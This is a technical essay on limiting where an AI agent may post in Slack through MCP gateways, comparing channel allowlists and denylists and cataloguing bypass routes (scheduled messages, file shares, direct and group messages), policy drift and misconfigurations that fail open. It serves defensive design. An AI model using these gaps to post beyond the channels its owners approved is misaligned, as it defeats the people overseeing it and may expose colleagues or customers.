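Even a correct ID restricts only the tools whose calls the gateway checks against it. A channel restriction usually starts as a rule on the message-sending tool, but Slack's official MCP server offers several other ways to create content that colleagues can see. The table lists them with the scopes that the user's token needs.

| Write action | Scope | Does a rule on the send-message tool cover it? |
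|---|---|---|
| Send a message | chat:write | Yes |
| Schedule a message | chat:write | No |
| Add a reaction | reactions:write | No |
| Create or update a canvas (a shared document in Slack) | canvases:write | No |
| Create or update a list (a table of records in Slack) | lists:write | No |
| Upload a file and share it in a channel | files:write | No, even if a message accompanies the file |
| Create a channel | channels:write or groups:write | No |
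| Open a direct or group message | im:write or mpim:write | No, but it covers messages sent there afterwards |

The server can also draft messages, but a draft isn't a write action in this sense because colleagues don't see it until someone sends it.

Scheduling is the most direct way around the rule, since an agent that can't send a summary to #general now may still be able to schedule one for a minute later. Both tools use chat:write, so the company can't withhold that scope to stop scheduling without also stopping ordinary sending. It has to apply the same channel rule to the scheduling tool or block that tool. The gateway checks a scheduled message only when the agent schedules it, so a message already waiting in Slack can still arrive in a channel that the owner has since removed from the allowlist.

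Sharing a file can also put text in a channel. The agent first requests an upload address and sends the file there, where nobody else can see it yet. It then calls a second tool, `slack_complete_file_upload`, which can share the file in a channel with a message, so the channel rule belongs on this tool. Because the file goes straight to the upload address, a gateway that reads only tool calls can't check its contents.

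Reactions do less damage, but a cheerful emoji on a redundancy announcement would still be inappropriate. Canvases and lists are harder to fit into a channel policy, because people may share one document in several places, and an edit changes what all its readers see. Creating a channel can't be checked against the list, because the new channel doesn't have an ID yet. The deployment agent needs none of these actions, so the simplest solution is to withhold their scopes and block the scheduling tool.

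This amounts to an allowlist of tools around the allowlist of channels. PolicyLayer's sample policy does the opposite. It restricts the channels where an agent can post and update messages and hides four destructive tools, but it allows all other tools by default. Judging by the tools listed in the same article, the agent could still add reactions and invite users in any channel that the token reaches.

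An allow entry and a deny entry with the same name may cover different actions. According to OpenClaw's *Configuration*, allowing the tool "write" also allows `apply_patch`, a second tool for changing files, on compatible models, but denying "write" leaves `apply_patch` available. OpenClaw documents this, but an administrator is unlikely to guess it from the name "write". She can deny the whole group of file tools instead. The equivalent check for Slack is to read the full list of tools and identify every one that can make something visible to other people.

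### Direct messages and threads

Slack's posting method uses the channel field for direct messages as well as channels. If the agent puts a user ID in that field, Slack opens a private conversation with that person. An allowlist of two channel IDs blocks such a call, but the denylist for #general, #announcements and #exec permits it, so the agent can message any colleague its token lets it contact.

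Group messages widen this gap. OpenClaw's `conversation-open` action accepts the IDs of up to eight people, not counting the account that makes the call, and opens a group message with them. If #exec has seven members, an agent that can't post in #exec can still send the same text to all seven in a group message, because the deny entry applies to the channel and not to its members.

A denylist could cover these cases with a rule on the form of the ID. In Slack's examples, the IDs of people start with U, direct messages with D and group messages with G. Slack chooses these letters, so employees can't widen the rule by renaming something, but the owner should check it against IDs from her own workspace. Some products instead have a separate switch for direct messages. *Restrict where Claude Tag operates*, Anthropic's guide to its Claude agent for Slack, describes one that is on by default,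 as in Inkeep's product.

Leaving direct messages open to an agent can cause harm even though only one person sees a mistake. In August 2026, Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, wrote that many people at the company connect their ChatGPT to Slack. He said people "really don't like" it when a coworker's ChatGPT contacts them to ask for help with a task, even if they would gladly do the same work for the coworker. He took this as a sign of how much people care about human relationships and helping each other (quoted in Willison, 2026).

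This is one executive's impression of one company, and it concerns requests for help. A notification, such as a message to the on-call engineer about a failed deployment, may still be welcome. But Brockman's colleagues objected to who was asking, not to the work or the number of readers, and a channel list has no entry for who is asking. A reasonable rule for the help agent is to answer direct messages but never start them. PraisonAI's "origin" entry can express this rule, but a list of channel IDs can't.

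A reply in a thread has the same channel ID as a new message in the main channel, so a channel list can only permit both or refuse both. A company might accept short answers under an employee's question in #general but not new posts there. To enforce this in Slack, the gateway would have to require `thread_ts`, which identifies the message that a reply belongs under. It would also have to refuse any call that sets `reply_broadcast` to true, because that shows the reply to everyone in the channel. Slack also has thread-only channels, where it rejects new top-level messages itself.

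An agent that is allowed to reply once in a thread may be able to keep replying. Claude Tag follows the replies in an active thread, and OpenClaw can treat a reply in a thread it has already joined as a mention of the agent. Someone can tell Claude Tag to stay quiet in a thread unless tagged, and an OpenClaw administrator can require a new mention each time in threads the agent started. A channel list doesn't limit these replies, because they all go to the same permitted channel.

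## Policy drift: how each list goes out of date

Policy drift is the growing gap between a list that was right when its owner wrote it and what she would want now. Even a list that holds the right IDs and covers every tool that posts can, a year later, permit posts she would refuse or block posts she would welcome. Drift happens when people create new channels, when existing channels gain new readers, and when owners make exceptions that nobody removes.

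### New channels

Suppose, for illustration, that the workspace of 400 channels gains 20 a month, net of archived ones, and that 5% of the new channels are sensitive, meaning that the owner would deny them if she knew about them. If the agent's token reaches every channel and nobody edits either list, then after t months the agent can post in 397 + 20t channels under the denylist of three, including t new sensitive ones.

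| Months | Channels in the workspace | Open under the denylist | New sensitive channels among them | Open under the allowlist |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 400 | 397 | 0 | 2 |
| 6 | 520 | 517 | 6 | 2 |
| 12 | 640 | 637 | 12 | 2 |
| 24 | 880 | 877 | 24 | 2 |

Even if #general, #announcements and #exec were the only sensitive channels at the start, the denylist covers just 3 of 15 after a year.

A narrower token reduces these numbers. If the agent uses a bot token with chat:write.public, and four in five new channels are public like the existing ones, the denylist leaves 510 channels open after a year. People probably make most sensitive channels private, so the agent could reach perhaps 3 of the 12. An open channel does no harm until the agent posts in it, and the deployment agent may never try. But new channels give the agent more plausible wrong places to post. An agent looking for where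 to report a deployment for a customer called Acme could easily choose a new #deploys-acme channel, which Acme's own staff read.

Drift can also reverse the earlier result for the help agent, where default permit caused 40 units of harm per 100 attempts and default deny caused 98. Suppose that channels grow as in the table, misplaced answers are spread evenly over the open channels, and one in a sensitive channel does as much harm as 2,000 blocked answers. After a year, the average harm of a misplaced answer has risen from 20 units to about 57, and default permit causes about 115 units of harm per 100 attempts, having become the worse policy in the ninth month. If a misplaced answer in a sensitive channel does only as much harm as 500 blocked ones, default permit remains better indefinitely, because sensitive channels never make up more than 5% of the total. An owner who chooses a denylist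 therefore needs some idea of how much harm a misplaced answer could do in the worst new channels, as well as how many new channels there will be.

The allowlist also goes out of date, because a new channel where the agent is needed stays blocked until someone adds it. For example, four new regional teams a year might each want deployment summaries in their own channel. If the owner takes two weeks to hear about each channel and add its ID, the teams go without summaries for a total of eight weeks, which is tolerable. For the help agent, an ordinary allowlist would be a chore to maintain. If the agent is welcome in 19 of every 20 new channels, its owner has to add 228 entries a year. If she does this once a month, an average of about ten channels are waiting for the agent.

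### Channels that agents open

Agents now add to this growth. In August 2026, Slack launched Slack Code, which gives an agent and its human colleagues a dedicated "code channel" when a task becomes too big for a thread (Slack, 2026). The agent can open the channel on its own. In a paper on the design, Slack describes a code channel as an ordinary public or private channel with extra properties, such as which agent is working there. Each new code channel is therefore another channel missing from the allowlist or denylist.

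GitHub Copilot, a coding agent, opens a code channel in 30% of its agent sessions, according to Slack. At that rate, a company whose engineers start ten Copilot agent sessions a day would get 60 code channels in a month of 20 working days, three times the growth in the table. Not all 60 would stay open, because an agent can archive a code channel when the task is done. Slack was promoting the product when it gave the 30% figure, and Copilot's rate may not be typical. The number of code channels could also rise, since Slack has opened the API for them to every developer.

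A closed code channel may still accept posts. Slack explains in its help pages that a code channel leaves a person's sidebar when it is closed or after seven days without activity, while archiving it stops new messages. A channel could therefore disappear from everyone's sidebar while an agent with a denylist could still post in it.

Denylists can't rely on the names of code channels either. Another agent generates each name from the request, so a deny pattern such as "legal-*" works only if that agent starts the name with "legal-". The channels may also contain work unrelated to code, since Slack suggests using them to write a marketing plan or mark up a legal contract.

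An allowlist causes the opposite problem for an agent that is supposed to use code channels. The agent can open one, but the gateway then refuses its posts there because the channel's new ID isn't on the list. The gateway could permit the ID that Slack returns when the agent creates the channel, and withdraw the permission when someone archives it. This exception is reasonable if the company can control who sees the channel. By default, a code channel is as private as the conversation where it began, but the agent or the user can change that, and members can add more people and other agents. A company that grants the exception should at least refuse public code channels that began in private conversations. The deployment agent posts only short summaries, so it doesn't need code channels.

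### When a listed channel gains new readers

Suppose #deploys has 40 members, all engineers, when the owner puts it on the allowlist. In the spring, one of them uses Slack Connect, which lets companies share channels, to invite six people from Acme so they can follow a release they are waiting for. By default, any full member of a paid Slack workspace can send such an invitation, though administrators can restrict this. The agent's next summary reports that the payments service failed for a different customer, and Acme's staff read it.

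The gateway applied its rule correctly. The owner had decided that 40 engineers could read deployment summaries, but her list recorded only the ID of the channel they were in. The channel's audience later changed without changing its ID, so the gateway still allowed the posts.

Judging by Slack's documentation, the owner probably can't rely on a new channel ID to alert her. Slack describes an ID change when a company starts to share certain private channels, but not when it starts to share a public channel such as #deploys. A public channel that becomes private also keeps its ID, though it used to get a new one, according to Slack's *More reasons to be a Conversations API convert* (2018).

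When a channel's ID does change, the problem is worse for a denylist than for an allowlist, where a stale entry would only block posts. Slack explains that private channels from before March 2021 have IDs that begin with G. When someone starts to share one of them with an outside company, Slack immediately gives it a new ID beginning with C, even if the outside company never joins. According to Slack's *channel_id_changed event*, the change is permanent. If #exec is one of these older channels and an executive invites the company's law firm, the denylist entry for #exec no longer matches anything. An agent that can reach the channel may then post there, just as outsiders are about to join.

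Sharing a channel has effects beyond the next summary:

- The invited company can read the channel's history, so Acme's staff can also read every summary the agent posted in #deploys before they came. No change to the list can undo that.
- A bot can send direct messages to outsiders who share a channel with it. Acme's six people therefore join C, the set of places the agent can reach, and the denylist permits messages to each of them.
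- Outsiders can write in the channel as well as read it. If the agent reads #deploys for instructions or background, Acme's staff can now supply text that influences what it does.

The audience can then keep growing without the company deciding anything further. According to Slack, if the invitation includes the wider of two permission levels, the invited organisation can add more of its own people and apps. One channel can connect up to 250 organisations. Slack doesn't let anyone add outsiders to #general, which is the channel that owners remember to deny.

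Changes inside the company are less conspicuous. Someone can add the 250-person sales department to #deploys without using Slack Connect. An administrator might also make a private channel on the allowlist public. Slack posts a notice in the channel when this happens, but an agent's owner who isn't a member won't see it. The channel's files also become public, and they stay public even if the administrator makes the channel private again. Under a denylist, converting a private channel to a public one also gives a bot with chat:write.public another channel to post in, even though neither its scopes nor its list has changed.

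Neither list protects against a new audience by itself, but an allowlist makes it practical to watch for one because its owner has two channels to check, compared with 637 under the denylist after a year.

The gateway can do part of the checking by looking up the channel in Slack before each post. Slack's *Conversation object* includes a flag, `is_ext_shared`, for channels shared with another organisation, and makes the app responsible for ensuring that its posts there suit both sides. The gateway could refuse to post when this flag is true. The flag is easily confused with `is_shared`, which also covers channels shared between workspaces of the same company. Neither flag would show that the sales department, or a contractor with an account in the company's own workspace, had joined the channel. To detect such changes, the owner could record the number of members when she approves a channel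 and have the gateway stop posting if that number doubles. This check is crude, since one wrong reader can matter more than 40 harmless ones, but it would have caught the arrival of 250 salespeople.

### Exceptions that nobody removes

In March, the payments team asks for deployment summaries in #payments-migration while it moves customers to a new system. The owner adds the channel's ID to the allowlist, and the summaries are useful. The migration ends in May. By August, the team is using the channel to discuss fees with a supplier, but the entry is still on the list. The owner has little incentive to remove it because nobody has asked for that and someone might complain.

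Research on access control in ordinary computer systems helps explain how exceptions begin. In *How do system administrators resolve access-denied issues in the real world?*, Xu and colleagues (2017) used administrators' online forums and mailing lists to study what administrators do when a system refuses somebody who should have access. In 38.1% of cases, the fix also granted too much access and created a vulnerability. Many of these errors occurred because administrators who didn't understand the refusal changed settings until it went away.

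This percentage probably doesn't apply to administrators in general, because people who ask for help on a forum tend to have harder problems than those who don't. It also measures fixes that were too broad from the start, whereas the exception for #payments-migration was right in March and wrong by August. Still, the pressure is similar, because a person is waiting and the administrator can stop as soon as the access works. *Multiview* presents a tool that could reduce the damage. It works out several ways to resolve a refusal, keeps the permissions in each to a minimum, and reports how each would affect the whole system. In a test, 20 participants used it on five real access problems. Such a tool helps an administrator add one channel instead of opening all of them, but the entry still has no expiry date.

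*Towards Continuous Access Control Validation and Forensics* (Xiang, Wu and colleagues, 2019) describes P-DIFF, a tool that detects policy changes after administrators have made them. It reads access logs rather than the configuration, which is often spread over several components that different teams manage. Each line of a typical log records who tried to do what to which object, and whether the system allowed it. From these lines, P-DIFF builds a decision tree, a series of yes-or-no questions that reproduces the system's decisions. Each branch ends in a sequence of allow-or-deny answers over time, rather than the single fixed answer of an ordinary decision tree, so a directory that the public could open in April but not in May appears as a policy change. P-DIFF then notifies an administrator, who decides whether the change was intended.

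Xiang and colleagues tested P-DIFF on data from five real systems, two of them from industrial companies. It detected between 86% and 100% of the policy changes, and on average 89% of the changes it reported were real. An administrator could tolerate about one false report in nine if reports were rare. When given an access that should not have been possible, P-DIFF identified the policy change that allowed it in 85% to 98% of cases.

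P-DIFF could detect the new #payments-migration entry in an agent's channel list if the agent had earlier tried to post there and been refused, because refusals would turn into permitted posts. It could not detect Acme's arrival in #deploys, because the gateway permitted posts both before and after. It would also miss a new channel under a denylist, since the policy has always permitted posts in unlisted channels. P-DIFF would also need a log that records the channel, which PolicyLayer's does not. Even a perfect detector of this kind would find when an exception starts but could not tell when it is no longer needed.

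### How far findings about human accounts apply to agents

Both studies concern servers, databases and similar systems, used mostly by people. Their findings about how administrators behave should apply fairly well to agents' lists, because people still edit these lists, often in a hurry and at a colleague's request. *Testing Access-Control Configuration Changes for Web Applications* (2025) describes access control as a continuous process instead of a one-time effort, much as Xiang and colleagues did six years earlier, and the same is true of access control for agents.

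The numbers apply less well here, because a list of channel IDs is simpler than the permissions of a web server with a database behind it, so an administrator has fewer ways to grant too much by accident. Xiang and colleagues also argue that excessive permissions go unnoticed because they cause no crashes or slowdowns, and cite a report that US companies take 206 days on average to detect a data breach. People notice an agent's misplaced post in a busy channel much sooner, though this doesn't apply to a permission that the agent hasn't used yet.

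When employees resign, most companies routinely close their accounts, which removes their permissions even if no one remembers them. A bot may keep running after the project that needed it has ended. It also can't tell when a channel's discussions no longer concern it. An engineer who could still post in #payments-migration would see the supplier discussion and probably keep quiet, while the agent would go on posting summaries as configured.

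For agents with varied work, permissions can go out of date within minutes. Christodorescu and colleagues give the example of an agent asked to comment on an issue in GitLab, a tool for managing software projects. The agent needs permission to write in that issue's comment box, but if the user then asks for a summary of the same issue, it should no longer need to write anything. The researchers consider clearing the agent's memory and working out new permissions for each task, which is secure but discards context the agent may need. They provide no measurements, so it is unclear how often permissions outlast a task in practice. A standing list of two channels is acceptable for the deployment agent because its task never changes, but a general assistant with the same kind of list would keep permissions from one task when it moved to the next.

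### Bots that accumulate channels

Channel memberships pile up much as exceptions do, but with even less supervision, because people may not think of inviting a bot as giving it a permission. For example, an engineer invites the deployment bot to an incident channel to post one update, and the bot stays after the incident ends. If a bot starts in two channels and people add it to three more each month without ever removing it, it will be in 38 after a year.

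If a company uses membership as its allowlist, the agent can now post in all 38 channels. A gateway with a separate allowlist still lets it post in only two, but the agent can read the other 36 if it has read scopes. It could then include information from an old incident channel in a summary it posts in #deploys. A denylist at the gateway gives little protection because these channels didn't exist when the list was written.

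Archiving solves part of this problem, because archived channels accept no messages unless someone reopens them. Code channels may make it worse, because any member can add another agent and Slack doesn't require anyone to remove that agent before closing the channel.

With a user token, the channel memberships belong to a person and change as that person's job changes. The engineer who had joined 85 channels when she connected the agent may become a manager and join a dozen more about hiring and pay. The agent can post in those too unless an allowlist prevents it. She joined them for good reasons, so someone reviewing her account would find nothing to correct.

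### Expiry dates, owners, reviews and alerts

An expiry date is the most direct fix for forgotten exceptions. If the owner had allowed #payments-migration only until 31 May, the gateway would have refused the August summaries even if nobody remembered to remove the channel. The community server's setting for posting takes only channel IDs, so with that server she would need to keep the dates elsewhere and have a script remove expired entries.

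Expiry is less suitable for permissions that the agent rarely uses. The alert to the finance team about broken invoicing goes out twice a year, and if its allowlist entry expires after three months, the company may not find out until the next incident. Such an entry needs a reminder before it expires. On a denylist, an expired entry opens the channel. If the owner takes #announcements off the denylist for a product launch, the removal should have an end date, after which the entry is restored, and the entry itself should never expire. An expiry date also doesn't help if Acme's staff join a channel months before that date.

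If each entry names an owner, the company has someone to ask whether the agent still needs the channel. The person who edits the list usually can't tell. For #deploys, the best owner is probably an engineer who would know if a customer had joined. But owners' names go out of date too. A team or an on-call role lasts longer than a person, though each member of a team may assume that another has checked.

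Periodic review covers more kinds of drift, but the work involved depends on the list. If one new sensitive channel appears each month, 12 accumulate between annual reviews of the denylist. Quarterly reviews reduce that to 3, but someone has to look at 60 new channels each time. If the reviewer recognises four in five of the sensitive ones, two or three of the year's 12 stay open to the agent, and reviews that cover only new channels will never find them. Reviewing the allowlist takes a few minutes, since it means checking the current members of two channels. It won't show where the agent is missing, so teams also need a way to request it.

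Alerts can arrive much sooner than the next review. *Baaz*, by Das, Bhagwan and Naldurg, describes a system that monitors changes to permissions, warns administrators about possible problems and recommends corrections. It looks for people who have wrongly lost or gained access. Because it monitors permissions directly, a system like this can report a new grant before anyone uses it, which P-DIFF cannot do.

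Slack reports some of the channel changes that make a list out of date. Slack's *channel_shared event* notifies subscribed apps when a channel becomes shared and when another outside workspace joins it. An app needs the right read scopes to receive these events for channels it hasn't joined. When a private channel's ID changes, Slack notifies only apps with access to that channel, so a monitoring app that can't see #exec gets no warning that the #exec deny entry has stopped working. Slack's audit log records each new code channel, the agent that opened it, and changes to the channel's membership.

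An alert still leaves the decision to someone who may be busy or asleep. A person can read every notice when there are 20 new channels a month, but may start to ignore them with another 60 code channels. In the clearest case, the gateway can act before anyone responds. It can suspend an allow entry as soon as Slack reports that outsiders can join the channel, then restore it when the owner agrees. If this happened to #deploys, its engineers might miss a day of summaries and would probably ask why. The gateway can't respond this way to #payments-migration, which is now about a supplier's fees, because Slack sends no event for that change.

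## Misconfiguration: how each list fails when written wrongly

A list can also be misconfigured from the start, meaning that a rule in it doesn't do what its author meant. The list fails closed if the gateway wrongly refuses posts as a result, and fails open if the gateway wrongly permits them. Some errors make an allowlist fail closed and a denylist fail open, as expected from the argument for fail-safe defaults, but several make an allowlist fail open too.

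### Rules that look for the wrong argument

A channel rule has to read the channel from the tool call, and MCP servers don't all put it in the same field. PolicyLayer lists arguments named `channel`, `channel_id` and `slack_channel`, and nested fields such as `target.channel`. If the owner's rule reads `channel` but the agent's tool sends `channel_id`, an allow rule refuses every post, while a deny rule never matches and so refuses none, according to PolicyLayer's account of its own gateway.

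According to *Writing policies*, part of PolicyLayer's documentation, a condition is unmet if the argument it reads isn't in the call. An allowlist goes in the `require` section, where an unmet condition blocks the call. A denylist goes in the `deny_if` section, which blocks a call only when a rule's conditions hold.

This account of PolicyLayer comes from its vendor, but Docker's *MCP policy reference* describes the same behaviour in a different gateway. If an argument is missing, a rule that permits the call doesn't match, so the gateway refuses the call by default. A rule that forbids the call doesn't match either, so it doesn't block the call.

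Engineers would notice within a day if #deploys were missing from the allowlist, because their summaries would not arrive. If #general were missing from the denylist, the summaries would arrive as usual, and nobody would learn that the agent could post in #general until it did.

An owner who needs a denylist can avoid this failure by writing the list as a requirement. In PolicyLayer's `require` section, the `not_in` operator can require a channel other than #general, #announcements and #exec. The agent can still post in the same 397 channels, but if the rule reads the wrong argument, the gateway refuses everything, so somebody notices the mistake.

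Badly combined conditions produce the same two failures. In PolicyLayer's policies, all the conditions in a group must hold at once. A single deny rule with three conditions, one for each channel, never matches, because no call names three channels. An allow rule with separate conditions for #deploys and #agent-output would refuse every post for the same reason.

A correct rule can also break when the server changes. In an older version of the community Slack server (slack-mcp-server), the posting tool took the message text in an argument named `payload`. A later version calls it `text`. The channel argument kept its name, but the owner can't count on that, and the project's installation instructions request the latest version. This is common. *Scanning the Harness* (Kapner, Soceanu and colleagues, 2026) examined 2,660 agent set-ups in public GitHub repositories and found that, of the 1,063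 with MCP configuration, 24.5% left the version of at least one server package open.

### Rules attached to the wrong tool

PolicyLayer's gateway applies channel rules by tool name and uses a separate default for tools with no entry. The company's sample policy has channel rules for `post_message` and `update_message`, and its default permits unlisted tools. The community server's posting tool is named `conversations_add_message`. If an owner copies the sample for that server, neither the allowlist nor the denylist applies, and the agent can post in every channel its token reaches.

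PolicyLayer tells readers to look up the server's tools before writing a policy, and recommends default deny as the safer start. With that default, the gateway would have blocked the posting tool altogether. But the documentation doesn't list unknown tool names among the errors the gateway catches when someone saves a policy.

A new tool can fall outside the rules in the same way. According to *Securing the Model Context Protocol (MCP)* (2025), almost all applications that connect agents to MCP servers enable new tools as soon as a server adds them, without asking the user. If an update adds a tool for scheduling messages and the policy permits by default, the agent can use it in any channel, whether the policy uses a channel allowlist or a denylist. Another gateway's *policy rules specification* has a similar default, under which access to a server includes all of its tools unless a rule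 restricts them.

### Restrictions left unset or empty

The community server has a channel setting, `SLACK_MCP_ADD_MESSAGE_TOOL`, and a setting for the tools it offers, `SLACK_MCP_ENABLED_TOOLS`. The table gives the relevant combinations from the project's documentation, as Glama reproduces it.

| Enabled-tools setting | Channel setting | Can the agent post? | In which channels? |
|---|---|---|---|
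| Not set | Not set | No | None |
| Not set | Two channel IDs | Yes | Only those two |
| Includes the posting tool | Not set | Yes | All |
| Includes the posting tool | Two channel IDs | Yes | Only those two |
| Leaves out the posting tool | Any value | No | None |

An owner can end up in the third row while trying to be careful. If she wants to limit the agent to a few tools, she will list them, including the posting tool. If she then forgets the channel setting or misspells its name, the agent can post anywhere its token allows. The server's code is consistent with the table, because once the posting tool is on the list of enabled tools, the server offers it without checking the channel setting. The code also checks for misspelt tool names, but a program would not normally detect a misspelt setting name.

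According to one sentence in the documentation, any write tool on the enabled list has no channel restrictions, but in the table, the restrictions still apply if the channel setting contains IDs. An older version of the code refused every post when the channel setting was empty, so an update could have allowed an agent with the settings in the third row to post anywhere when it previously couldn't post at all.

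An empty list can have the same effect. Suppose the owner wants to suspend the agent for a weekend, so she deletes both channel IDs and leaves this:

```
SLACK_MCP_ENABLED_TOOLS=conversations_history,conversations_add_message
SLACK_MCP_ADD_MESSAGE_TOOL=
```

An empty allowlist should permit no channels, but the server's code treats an empty setting as a missing one. If an operator has listed the enabled tools and then deletes every channel from the allowlist to stop the agent from posting, the agent can post in all channels instead. If she had never listed the enabled tools, the same deletion would have stopped the agent.

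In PolicyLayer's policies, the effect of an empty entry depends on which part is empty. A `require` rule with an empty list of channels should block every post, since no channel is in the list. A `require` section with no rules sets no conditions, so the agent can post anywhere. An empty `deny_if` section blocks nothing, but a deny rule with no conditions always matches and blocks every call.

Other products also default to the most permissive setting when a restriction is missing. OpenClaw uses "full" when an administrator omits the security level for the commands an agent may run. Assay, which checks tool calls against a policy, lets a call through with a warning if the policy allows the tool but sets no limits on its arguments. An administrator can make Assay refuse such calls instead, which would have caught the missing channel list.

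### Typing mistakes, including one in the software

A mistyped channel ID is very unlikely to match another real channel, so the entry almost always does nothing. If the entry for #deploys is mistyped on an allowlist, the agent's summaries stop. A mistyped denylist entry for #general lets the agent post there, with no sign of the error. Entering a channel's name instead of its ID has the same effect.

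Punctuation can do more damage. Suppose the owner of the help agent writes a denylist for the community server but forgets the first exclamation mark:

```
SLACK_MCP_ADD_MESSAGE_TOOL=C_GENERAL,!C_ANNOUNCEMENTS,!C_EXEC
```

The server goes by the first entry, so it now treats the list as an allowlist. No channel ID begins with an exclamation mark, so the second and third entries match nothing and the agent may post only in #general. Employees would soon notice that the agent had stopped answering in other channels. However, an agent that sees the policy in the error message might try posting in #general instead.

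The server's programmers made a similar mistake. In an older version of the code, which Glama also reproduces, the function that checks channels ends with `return !isNegated`, where `isNegated` is true for a denylist. This line decides whether to permit channels that match no entry, and the exclamation mark reverses the answer. As a result, an allowlist of #deploys and #agent-output permits all 400 channels, and a denylist of three channels refuses all 400. The code discussed earlier doesn't have this error, because it permits an unlisted channel only under a denylist.

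An owner with the faulty version could have written a correct allowlist and still had no restriction on where the agent posted. The log would have contained no refusals, but she would expect the same from an agent that kept to its channels. An owner with a denylist would have discovered the fault with the first post.

In Docker's gateway, an administrator can add `@requireApproval` to a permission so that a person must confirm each call. If she writes `@requireConsent` instead, the gateway grants the permission without requiring confirmation.

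### Leftover rules and open sessions

SecureAuth's *Limit an agent to one Slack channel* shows how to use the company's gateway to restrict a deployment bot to #deploys. The administrator creates one rule that allows the Slack tools for reading and sending messages if the call has the channel ID for #deploys. A call with any other ID doesn't match the rule, so the gateway refuses it by default.

A rule that allows an agent to post in #deploys keeps it out of other channels only if no other rule allows those posts. SecureAuth's gateway comes with a rule called "Allow all", and if it is still active, a post to #general matches it and succeeds. The new rule then restricts nothing, although it looks correct on the screen and the agent's summaries arrive in #deploys. The same can happen in any system where permissions add up. Runlayer, another vendor, grants whatever any matching allow rule permits,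 so somebody else's broad rule can undo a narrow one. In Docker's policies, a permission that specifies no action matches every request.

A leftover "Allow all" rule doesn't affect a denylist if deny rules take precedence, because a denylist already permits everything it doesn't block. The rule does defeat an allowlist, and the obvious remedy is to remove it, but SecureAuth warns that removal affects the whole organisation. Every agent that depended on the rule loses access immediately, so an administrator has to write allow rules for all of them first. That work is a good reason to postpone the removal, and it probably explains any "Allow all" rule still in place a year later.

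SecureAuth's gateway prepares an agent's policy when the agent connects, so a change to either list doesn't affect a connected agent until it reconnects. The guide mentions this because an administrator who tests a new rule too soon will see forbidden posts succeed and conclude that the rule is wrong. The delay is a bigger problem when an owner removes #payments-migration from the allowlist, because a deployment agent that stays connected can keep posting there for weeks. PolicyLayer applies a changed policy without a new connection, while the community server reads its settings from its environment, so an owner who edits them has to restart the server.

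### Edits that widen a list

PolicyLayer's reason for keeping a denylist behind an allowlist is that someone may accidentally widen the allowlist while reorganising the policy. The change may add one extra ID or permit every channel. In the community server, the value "true" permits all channels, and an engineer who can't work out why a post fails may set it to check whether the list is to blame. If the post succeeds and she doesn't restore the list, all channels stay permitted.

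Widening an allowlist by mistake produces no refusals, so it triggers no warning. The same is true of deleting a denylist entry, which is arguably worse because deleting one of three lines is easier to overlook than replacing two channel IDs with "true".

### How often people make such errors

The best-known counts of configuration errors come from firewalls, which use a list of rules to decide what traffic may enter or leave a network. Wool (2004), in *A Quantitative Study of Firewall Configuration Errors*, examined 37 rule sets from companies and institutions, all for one firewall product and collected in 2000 and 2001. He looked for 12 errors and found each of nine in more than half of the firewalls. Only one firewall had just one error. Almost 80% allowed both any kind of service in from outside and insecure access to the firewall itself.

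Wool (2010) repeated the exercise in *Trends in Firewall Configuration Errors*, checking 84 rule sets from two manufacturers' firewalls, collected between 2003 and 2005, against a new list of 36 errors. More than 60% of the firewalls had a rule that allowed any service to any destination, the closest equivalent of a leftover "Allow all".

Firewalls of this kind normally block traffic that no rule permits, so most of these errors are allowlists failing open. This counts against the belief that allowlists fail safely. But Wool counted only errors that let too much through, so his figures can't show whether these are more common than errors that block too much. The rule sets came from organisations willing to pay for an audit, and Wool helped found a company that sells such audits. He acknowledges that the samples are small and may over-represent badly configured firewalls.

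Wool's finding about size is more useful here than the rates. In the later study, the number of errors was roughly 8 × log₁₀(complexity) − 10, where complexity depends on the number of rules, network objects and connections. A rule set with a complexity of 1,000 would have about 14 of the 36 errors, and one with 10,000 about 22. A list of two channels is far simpler than these, though Wool found two very small rule sets with at least six of the 12 errors. A company with dozens of agents behind one gateway should probably give each agent its own short policy, much as Wool recommends adding a separate firewall rather than another set of rules on the main firewall.

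Better defaults reduce errors less than vendors might hope. In the 2004 study, newer software versions had different defaults and a new set-up assistant, which could have prevented five of the 12 errors. The average number of errors fell only from 9.63 to 7.17, probably because people who upgraded kept their old rules, according to Wool. In the 2010 study, newer versions had no fewer errors. A gateway vendor that switches its default from permit to deny should expect similarly limited improvement unless it also changes existing policies.

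Measurements of AI agents are more recent but less closely related to channel lists. Of the set-ups that Kapner and colleagues examined, 67 gave the agent broad permission to run commands. That is 2.5% of all the set-ups and 12.6% of the 533 that had settings files or similar components. The `allowed-tools` field, part of the reusable instructions for coding agents, contained broad entries in 3.8% of set-ups. In Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, this field lets the agent use the named tools without asking and leaves the other tools available, so it isn't an allowlist despite its name. Some owners surely wanted the broad permissions, and the researchers didn't observe what the agents did, so these percentages aren't error rates.

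*Give Them an Inch and They Will Take a Mile* (2026) classifies 46.4% of the 6,137 MCP servers it covers as insecure in how they authorise callers. These servers either lacked authorisation or stored it and reused it for later calls. This resembles the problem of old sessions, but it concerns who may call a server, not which channels a call may name. *An Empirical Study of Model Context Protocol Applications* (2026) adds a reason to take small errors seriously. In 85.2% of the applications it covers, the list of servers is in a file, and developers mostly set tool controls in advance, so no person is there to question a call that a bad setting allows.

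### When an allowlist fails open

The cases so far suggest a narrower claim, that allowlist errors are safe when the gateway still consults the allowlist but an entry doesn't match because of a wrong argument, a mistyped ID or conditions that can't all be true. The gateway then blocks the post by default.

The claim doesn't hold when an error takes the allowlist out of the decision. A misspelt tool name, an empty setting or a leftover "Allow all" can leave the decision to another rule or default, and if that one permits posts, the channel IDs on the allowlist have no effect. The claim also fails when an edit adds too much to the list, which is how most of the firewalls in Wool's study went wrong.

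An allowlist is still the better choice for the deployment agent, because a denylist fails open in nearly all of these cases and in the first group as well. But having an allowlist doesn't guarantee that unlisted channels are closed, so an owner has to check by having the agent try to post in one.

### Testing a channel policy

Three test posts reveal most of these errors. A post to #deploys must succeed, and a post to a forbidden channel such as #general must fail. A post to a channel on neither list must fail under an allowlist and succeed under a denylist.

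People tend to stop after the first post, which can't detect a list that fails open. The second can, but if the policy is broken, the whole company reads the test. The owner can avoid this by running a copy of the MCP server behind the same policy, with the token of a test bot that can send messages but belongs to no channels and doesn't have chat:write.public. Slack will then reject any post that the policy lets through, and the error message will show whether the policy or Slack refused it. The test of #deploys still needs the real bot.

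The source of the refusal matters in every test. If Slack rejects a post to #general because the bot isn't a member, the policy may still allow every channel. In SecureAuth's audit log, a refusal by its gateway appears as `blocked_by_policy`, with no rule listed if the default caused it. That is the correct result for an unlisted channel.

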